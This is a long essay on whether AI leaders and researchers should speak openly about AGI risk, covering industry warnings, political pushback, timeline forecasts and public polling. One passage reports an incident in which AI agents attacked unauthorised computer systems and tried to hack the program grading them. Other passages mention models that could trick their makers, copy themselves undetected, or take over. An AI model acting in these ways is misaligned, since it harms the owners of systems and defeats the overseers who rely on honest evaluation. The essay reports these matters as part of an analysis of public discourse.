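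Other leaders were also inconsistent. Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, well before Microsoft reportedly tried to remove the clause. Zuckerberg, one of Baum's doubters in 2018, later committed his company, now called Meta, to "building full general intelligence". Schmidt, the other doubter, predicted in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years. A few months later, he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI because it distracted from building useful technology. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI "czar", called AGI "overhyped".

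Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also dislikes the term AGI, but he has not used that as a reason to say less about the technology. He prefers "powerful AI", which he said could arrive by 2027 and bring an age of health and abundance, provided it did not kill everyone. In January 2026 he published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) describes it as a warning about imminent risks.

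Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has been the most determined to reassure the public. In July 2026 he said that warnings about AI had served their purpose and that some AI leaders were now frightening Americans with predictions of unemployment (The News International, *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public*, 2026). In August he advised AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he was telling CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out the change of tone. The advice and the forecast are compatible, though, because the advice was conditional and a company can lose control of an AI system without the world ending.

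Huang told CBS that concerns about AI safety were legitimate but that "scaring people is unnecessary". He thought AI companies should put engineers to work on safety and answer for any harm under existing law. A few days later the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe, and Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". "Those predictions are hurtful," he added, suggesting that fear of AI might put young people off college. Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself calls such estimates a "wild guess".

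Huang is right that nobody has calculated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but that is a reason to doubt his 0% too. Zero is also harder to defend than most numbers, because it requires ruling out every way a catastrophe could happen. His claim is easier to defend because it covers only the end of the world, and only the next few years, but somebody who hears "0%" on television may not notice those limits.

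His company would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, but there is no public evidence that he privately believes anything else.

### The warnings of September 2026

Huang was responding to the events of the previous two weeks. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people.

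According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not claim it was fake. In his account, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

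Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon rather than playing down the resignation. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His personal estimate has no more science behind it than Hinton's, but it is about as good evidence as outsiders ever get of what a senior employee believes.

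On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company involved, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

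Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he wrote elsewhere in the essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which lets outsiders examine the work but does not slow it.

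Three rivals endorsed Dario Amodei's essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, as writing "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but the direction was correct. The endorsements were short, and none of the three said how much he would slow down.

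Whatever their motives, AI executives were not downplaying AGI when they said their rivals were right about its dangers and that everyone should build it more slowly. Tobacco executives made no similar statement about cigarettes and cancer.

### Washington asks for quiet

Trump rejected the calls for more regulation, saying existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. "I'm not going to stifle growth," he wrote. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Congress was in no hurry to regulate either. By October some politicians wanted the executives to talk less.

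Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". He cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in the company while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve people's lives and strengthen national security.

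It is odd for Anthropic to sell shares while warning that its product could lead to catastrophe. But it could resolve this by dropping either the product or the warning, and Moreno's letter gives no reason to think the warning is false. If Amodei does believe there is a 25% chance of disaster, the people investing their savings are among those who most need to hear it.

Later that month Maria Curi of the news site Axios reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that even officials and lawmakers who favoured AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products", provided they did so safely. Lawmakers and White House advisers saw the executives as a political liability, she wrote. Politicians wanted help persuading a hostile public that AI would benefit it, but the executives swung between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance.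 Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI's value.

The Democrats Curi quotes had different complaints. Representative Ro Khanna objected that Altman was asking the world to accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, and said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Murphy saw a chance to attack Trump for his closeness to technology billionaires. Neither asked for less discussion of danger, and *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that senior Democrats were demanding new restrictions on AI a month later. The word "Washington" therefore overstates how much politicians agreed. The clearest demand for less talk of danger came from Moreno and from White House advisers whom Curi does not name.

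These officials accepted big claims about AI as long as nobody said that it might kill people. Trump had ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence", Moreno used the phrase throughout his letter, and Trump has said that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

The administration also had the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had told it too little. Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies as soon as it finished its reviews. If the official is right, Anthropic spoke frankly about hypothetical disasters but was slow to disclose actual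 incidents. Officials could reasonably want less of that talk and more disclosure, though this does not answer Hubinger or Coxon.

Amodei kept speaking publicly about AI risk. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

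### What employees reportedly believe

ExxonMobil's case was damning because of the gap between what its scientists found and what its publicity claimed. A similar, though not identical, gap may exist at the AI companies. More than two dozen people told Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit before safety, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

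The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. Still, two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and Hubinger had already said something similar under his own name.

The leaders' public statements are less reassuring than ExxonMobil's were. Altman said his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development was the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". When Axios asked about the employees' fears, OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It cited a recent model whose training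 it had delayed for security reasons.

Any gap is therefore mostly about specifics. Executives tell the public that future AI could be catastrophic, while some employees reportedly think the companies cannot reliably control models they have already built. Someone who hears only the general warning may assume the trouble is still some years away. Executives who often talk about extinction can therefore still downplay a risk by leaving out the more immediate problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether the executives share their employees' view and are withholding it, or have looked at the same models and disagree.

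### Is alarm a sales pitch?

Many critics think the warnings are self-serving. Some say they advertise the product. Serazio argues that AI companies are asking for vast sums of money, so they must be selling something vastly powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Such a technology would also seem capable of everyday tasks like handling email. He notes that prominent researchers and executives issued similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before investors put hundreds of billions of dollars more into AI.

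Serazio argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not", in response to Coxon's insistence that his own warning was "not a marketing stunt". He does not say that the danger is invented. His argument works better for AI than it would for most products, because an AI system able to outwit its makers would have to be very capable, whereas an airline gains nothing by saying that its planes might crash. But Serazio offers no evidence that the warnings have won customers, and he describes AI as deeply unpopular. Investors are a more plausible audience. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that the company's shares soared on 30 November, the day Amodei shared his second essay. The timing does not show that the essay caused the rise, but the essay evidently did not frighten investors away.

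A second version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A large company can afford evaluators, lawyers and months of testing that might ruin a small one, and a limit on the pace of progress helps whichever company is ahead when the limit begins. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Experts and former government evaluators interviewed by the Associated Press thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Huang went further and claimed the companies wanted relief from laws that already applied to them.

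Some of the evidence is consistent with self-interest. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If Warren and Blumenthal are right, Anthropic was among the companies that objected to compulsory government review in May, four months before its chief executive called for outside evaluators and new rules. But if companies race because they fear their rivals, as Coxon's account suggests, they would need a joint agreement to slow down without falling behind. An honest plan and a self-serving one would therefore both include coordination. They would differ in whether the rules tightly bound the leading companies and whether those companies accepted rules they had not written.

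Critics also disagree about what the companies stand to gain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race, had managed two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that their finances could be the real reason for a slowdown. Either explanation could be true, but if both good and bad finances can explain a company's warnings, its finances reveal little about its motives.

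The same goes for reassurance. Huang's calm suits Nvidia, which profits if AI companies keep buying chips at full speed. Amodei's alarm may also suit Anthropic, which may profit if people think its models are powerful enough to be frightening. Politicians can gain either way. Trump has staked much of his economic message on AI, while in September, weeks before the midterm elections, legislators were finding they could win votes by cracking down on it. Someone who dismissed every speaker with something to gain would have to dismiss both Huang and Amodei, and would learn nothing about AGI by doing so.

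Statements and actions that go against the speaker's own interests are more useful evidence. Coxon gave up a career in a booming industry. Hubinger admitted that his employer had no plan for superintelligence, which reflects badly on the company. Altman postponed a share sale that could have raised a fortune, though he may also have had financial reasons. These are signs of sincerity, but they don't show that the speakers are right.

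Internal records would be better evidence. People know that ExxonMobil's publicity differed from its own scientists' work because they can compare the two. Warren and Blumenthal asked the administration to hand over its drafts and its correspondence with the AI companies by 19 October. Those papers could show what the executives said about the risks in private.

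## Is AGI too vague or too distant to discuss with the public?

People can want less talk of AGI for reasons other than calming the public. Some researchers think the term is too vague to be useful, or that AGI is too far off to matter yet, and some critics think talking about it distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

### Is the term too vague?

In 2025, both Sam Altman and the computer scientist Julian Togelius found the term AGI unhelpful. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) calls it undefinable, although he had recently written a short book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*.

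If AGI means a system that can solve every possible problem, it cannot exist. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method does better than any other when you average over all possible problems. If AGI means a system that is good at the kind of thinking people do, someone has to decide whether falling in love, tying shoelaces and making a carbonara count as thinking. They also have to decide how much training the system may have first, how fast it must work and what it may cost.

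The best definition Togelius can think of is that an AGI would do about 90% of economically important, non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average professional, given only a simple prompt or a single example. But the economically important tasks keep changing. Monks copied books by hand until the printing press replaced that work, so on a literal reading people have already reached AGI several times. Togelius considers fixing the list at the tasks of January 2025, but objects that AGI would then mean something else a year later. If the list instead included every task that people will ever find valuable, nobody could test whether a system met the definition.

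The objection to a fixed list is rather weak. Statisticians measure inflation with a list of goods they have to revise from time to time, and inflation is still worth measuring. Togelius is more convincing when he argues that people in conversation mean different things by AGI. Someone who says AGI will arrive by 2030 may mean a chatbot that writes excellent code and essays, while one listener pictures autonomous robots and another pictures something with godlike powers. The word also suggests AGI will arrive on a particular day, though AI is already far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

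Togelius also complains that the term "AGI" scares people because it sounds like something that would replace them. This is his only reason about keeping people calm, and it isn't a good one, since an exact description of a system that could do somebody's job would scare them too. But he wants people to say more about what AI can do, not less, and he praises Dario Amodei for avoiding the term while going into detail about particular fields.

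*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to the goal as well as the word. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the co-authors, gives plainer examples of several of these traps in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025).

- Illusion of consensus: people who share a word assume that they share a goal. Amodei has defined AGI as smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested that it is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.
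- Supercharging bad science: a vague idea is hard to test, so researchers can present almost anything as progress towards it. One team took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what society should want as purely technical. Some have proposed definitions of "universal intelligence", for instance, without examining the values built into them.
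- Goal lottery: people adopt a goal because of money, prestige or luck, whatever its merits. Developers chase top scores on popular benchmarks, though these are a poor guide to how a system performs in real use.
- Generality debt: people put off hard decisions in the hope that a general system will deal with them later. Some experts accept higher energy use now because they hope AGI will solve the climate crisis.
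- Normalised exclusion: the people whom AI will affect have little say in what researchers aim for. Labour unions have had little input into AGI, although its developers mostly agree that it should transform work.

Clearer language would help with two of the traps, the illusion of consensus and bad science. The others are mainly reasons to think AGI is a poor goal for research. They may be good reasons, but some of the world's richest companies are pursuing AGI anyway, and people cannot object to a project they have not heard about. Anyone who worries that unions have too little say in AGI should want union members to hear more about it.

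Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, whom Togelius credits with the term, helped to write a paper that tries to define AGI more precisely by separating how well a system performs from how general it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that careful definitions could avoid some of the traps. But they think the word has so many utopian and dystopian associations that it will keep blurring hype and reality however carefully researchers define it. They may be right, but a speaker can still discuss the subject without using the word.

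### How to say it without the word

Suppose that Ruth, the imaginary researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, is about to tell a journalist, "AGI will probably arrive by 2030, and it could be a disaster." To replace the term, she has to say which tasks the system could do, how well it would do them, how much help it would need and what it would cost. She might say this instead:

"I think it's more likely than not that by the end of 2030 a company will sell an AI system that can do 90% of the tasks office workers were paid to do in January 2025. Given a short written request, it would do these tasks about as well as an average professional and for less money."

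Anyone could check this in 2031 by giving the system a sample of those tasks. But Ruth has left out the disaster, and when she tries to put it back, she finds that it depends on different abilities:

"I worry about AI that can break into other computers, copy itself onto them and work towards its own goal for weeks without anybody noticing. I think there's a one-in-ten chance that something like that ends in catastrophe."

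An AI system might be able to do all this long before it could do 90% of office work, so the two halves of Ruth's original sentence need separate evidence. Togelius warns that being precise may change a speaker's argument, often by narrowing it.

The longer version is probably no less frightening than the original, and a newspaper may still shorten it to "Expert fears AGI by 2030". But a reader who disagrees with Ruth can now say which part is wrong. Reassurances should be specific too. If Ruth's colleague Martin says that AGI is decades away, he is being as vague as she was, and he should say which tasks he thinks AI will still be unable to do in 2045.

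### Is AGI too far away?

In March 2025, people who thought AGI was distant found support in a survey that AAAI (2025) conducted for its presidential panel. Salvaggio quotes its finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Scaling up means using current methods with more data and computing power. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the optimism of Altman and Amodei, and presented it as support for Yann LeCun, who had said that scaling up large language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

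The survey question was about current AI approaches, not about when AGI would arrive. A researcher could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected a new technique to produce AGI in 2028 or in 2128. The result therefore does not establish the claim in Salvaggio's title that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent, though that claim may have been true. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went further by narrowing "current AI approaches" to large language models. "Dead end" is also much stronger than what the respondents said, because a method that is not enough by itself can still be part of one that works.

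It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students and 67% based mainly in universities. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. So the 76% may cover only the respondents who chose the AGI questions, and they may not be typical of the rest.

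AI has improved a great deal since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

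The rate of improvement is better established than the 27-hour time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

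METR's graph does not show that AI may soon replace a large part of the office workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share it often imply this. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, even though the tasks have checkable answers. Developers improve AI partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can make that check, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

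METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

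An earlier METR study had a bigger effect on forecasters. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

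Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 AI will probably become so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Before the update, even the most bullish of them had given AI only a 50% chance of reaching that level before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They wrote the update in a hurry and admit that the modelling may contain mistakes, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

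Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg also expects "Minimal AGI" soon. He put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50% and gave 65% as a provisional estimate. "Minimal AGI" is a less demanding milestone than AI that beats top experts at everything.

Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has later dates still. Its panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens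 by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR published its estimates, so some members may have changed their minds since.

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. AI could surpass the best AI researchers years before it surpassed the best people in every office occupation, because a single lagging occupation would delay the second milestone. But the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and discusses the many sceptics elsewhere in the article.

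An intelligence explosion is less certain than the automation of AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI must do more research work, this work must increase the total research effort, and the extra effort must make AI more capable still. He thinks METR's evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage, because a moderate recent rise in AI's capability greatly increased the research work it could do. He is less sure about the second, because researchers need computing power for their experiments and could run short of it however much AI labour they have. He concludes that an explosion is "far from inevitable".

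It is no longer reasonable to offer the common reassurances that no serious expert expects AGI soon, that AI can manage only short tasks, or that AGI is certainly decades away. The 2016 claim that superhuman robots were probably not possible looks less plausible now than it did then. The AAAI survey does not support any of these statements, because its 76% result does not specify a date.

A speaker can still reasonably say that AI may not surpass people in every office job until the 2040s or later, that methods which work for code may not work for judgement, and that nobody knows whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. These are good answers to someone who insists that AGI will arrive next year, but they don't justify avoiding the subject. Even Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of something well beyond AGI before 2029, and 2047 is soon enough to matter to anyone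 choosing a career now.

### Does AGI distract from present harms?

In 2023 Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and its comparison of such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

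The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument that year in the Scientific American article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". As Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, stories about what AI might do one day draw attention away from harm it has demonstrably done, which suits the companies responsible. Such critics point to biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. They want people to worry about AI as it is now, so they are not trying to reassure anybody.

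The philosopher Huw Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Regulators will have to deal with both, and decisions they make now may limit what they can do later. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. He thinks the editors overlooked this, and that they could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concerns of leading AI scientists so confidently.

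The two camps also have more in common than those making the argument suggest. AAAI's panel noted in 2025 that the two camps had long campaigned together against lethal autonomous weapons.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a result they like.

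One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

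The headlines about extinction made readers think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The rise in the third experiment was smaller, at 0.12 points, and could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

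Reading about extinction could slightly distract the public from present harms, but the better evidence is against it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.051, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to ignore the result. But the third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points that was indistinguishable from zero.

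The experiments cannot show whether talk of extinction distracts legislators and funders. The participants were ordinary people who had just read a few headlines, and they could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. A committee with time for only one more hearing, or a foundation with a fixed budget, must choose. The first two experiments also made people choose by asking them to rank outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

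Another problem is that the control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an article about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. Researchers would have to track front pages, committee agendas and grants over several years to find out whether this happens. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

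So Bender and Hanna may still be right about where officials' time and money go. If they are, the remedy is to press officials to do more about biased software and deepfakes, which doesn't require playing down AGI. A legislator short of time may reasonably take up hiring software first, but needs to hear about both risks to weigh that choice properly.

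## Does open talk about the dangers of AI do harm?

There is no sign that the public panicked in September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI industry reached a huge audience. The results of the clearest before-and-after polls barely changed. People who want experts to say less about AGI often assume that the public would panic, or become frightened enough to do something foolish. But warnings may do harm in other ways, by making people despair or by persuading companies and governments to build AGI before somebody else does.

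### Do people panic?

Sociologists who study disasters use the word "panic" more strictly than newspapers do. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), Enrico Quarantelli defined it as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by "nonsocial and nonrational" flight. By this definition, a man in a burning theatre is panicking if he forgets his children and claws at a locked door when there is an open one beside it, but not if he hurries out with them, however frightened he is. Quarantelli thought panic happened mainly when people believed they were about to be trapped and felt powerless and alone.

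Panic is rare. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke drew on about fifty years of research and concluded that people in fires, earthquakes and other disasters usually keep their heads and help each other, including strangers. Early reports blamed panic for a 1977 fire that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, but survivors mostly described people leaving in order and looking after their companions. On 11 September 2001, nearly everyone below the floors the planes hit got out of the World Trade Center.

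Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials often fear public panic, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to switch from search and rescue to dealing with looters. Many of the reports of violence that had alarmed the authorities turned out to be false or exaggerated.

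These findings apply to AI only in part. Panic in Quarantelli's sense involves flight, and people cannot flee a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so a warning about one almost by definition won't cause it. People can also dread AI for years, whereas a fire is over in hours, so evacuation studies provide little evidence about that dread. The lesson about officials applies better. They have often expected the public to behave worse than it did, so even an experienced person's prediction of panic needs evidence.

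Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, used the word "panic" loosely, to mean the frenzied debate and political scrambling that followed the September warnings. His main complaint was that journalists had hardly questioned what the industry's researchers told them. That is a good reason to question researchers more closely, but it doesn't justify researchers saying less. The most drastic private reactions came from insiders, and even those were too orderly to count as panic. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that some of his colleagues had looked at rural property.

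### How worried was the public already?

Americans were worried about AI long before September 2026. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey, in June 2026, included 3,488 adults.

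During the months of the jump in Pew's figures, ChatGPT came into wide use, and researchers and executives published two well-known warnings, an open letter in March 2023 and a statement about extinction that May. Both the chatbot and the warnings may have contributed, and Pew's figures cannot separate their effects. If the warnings caused the jump, three more years of them had no further effect that Pew's question could measure.

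Other survey questions show a later rise. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens at about the same time and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, 17% expected a positive one, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

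Belief that AI will cause extinction is harder to measure, because the answers depend heavily on the question. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Eight months later Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. Many people probably have no settled view and respond to the wording, which would explain the gap better than half the worried people calming down in eight months. Only 6% of Jain's voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

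AI researchers are calmer than the public, mainly because they expect more good from the technology. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers with the British public's answers to the same questions in 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of the researchers, thought AI could not improve people's lives at all. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms.

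The researchers also wrote down their biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of aligning and controlling AI. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The answers are weak evidence for that, because someone who worries most about cybercrime may still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the median estimate in the survey that Kauk reported. O'Donovan and colleagues also ran their survey more than two years ago, and only about 5% of the people they invited completed it.

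O'Donovan and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, that may give a better description. About 41% of the scientists were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The scientists were also less often sceptical of AI.

Some reassurance would therefore be accurate. If a voter thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity, an expert can truthfully say that most researchers are less pessimistic. The expert would also have to say that few researchers put the chance at zero.

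### Did the warnings of September 2026 change anything?

The main warnings, from Coxon, Hubinger and several chief executives, came between 8 and 12 September. If frank talk makes the public panic, it should have done so then.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) provides the best before-and-after comparison. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The rise may be chance, because the margin of error is about 3 points for each poll and about 4 for the difference between them. Of those polled, 69% had followed the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight, so missing the news doesn't explain why the change was so small.

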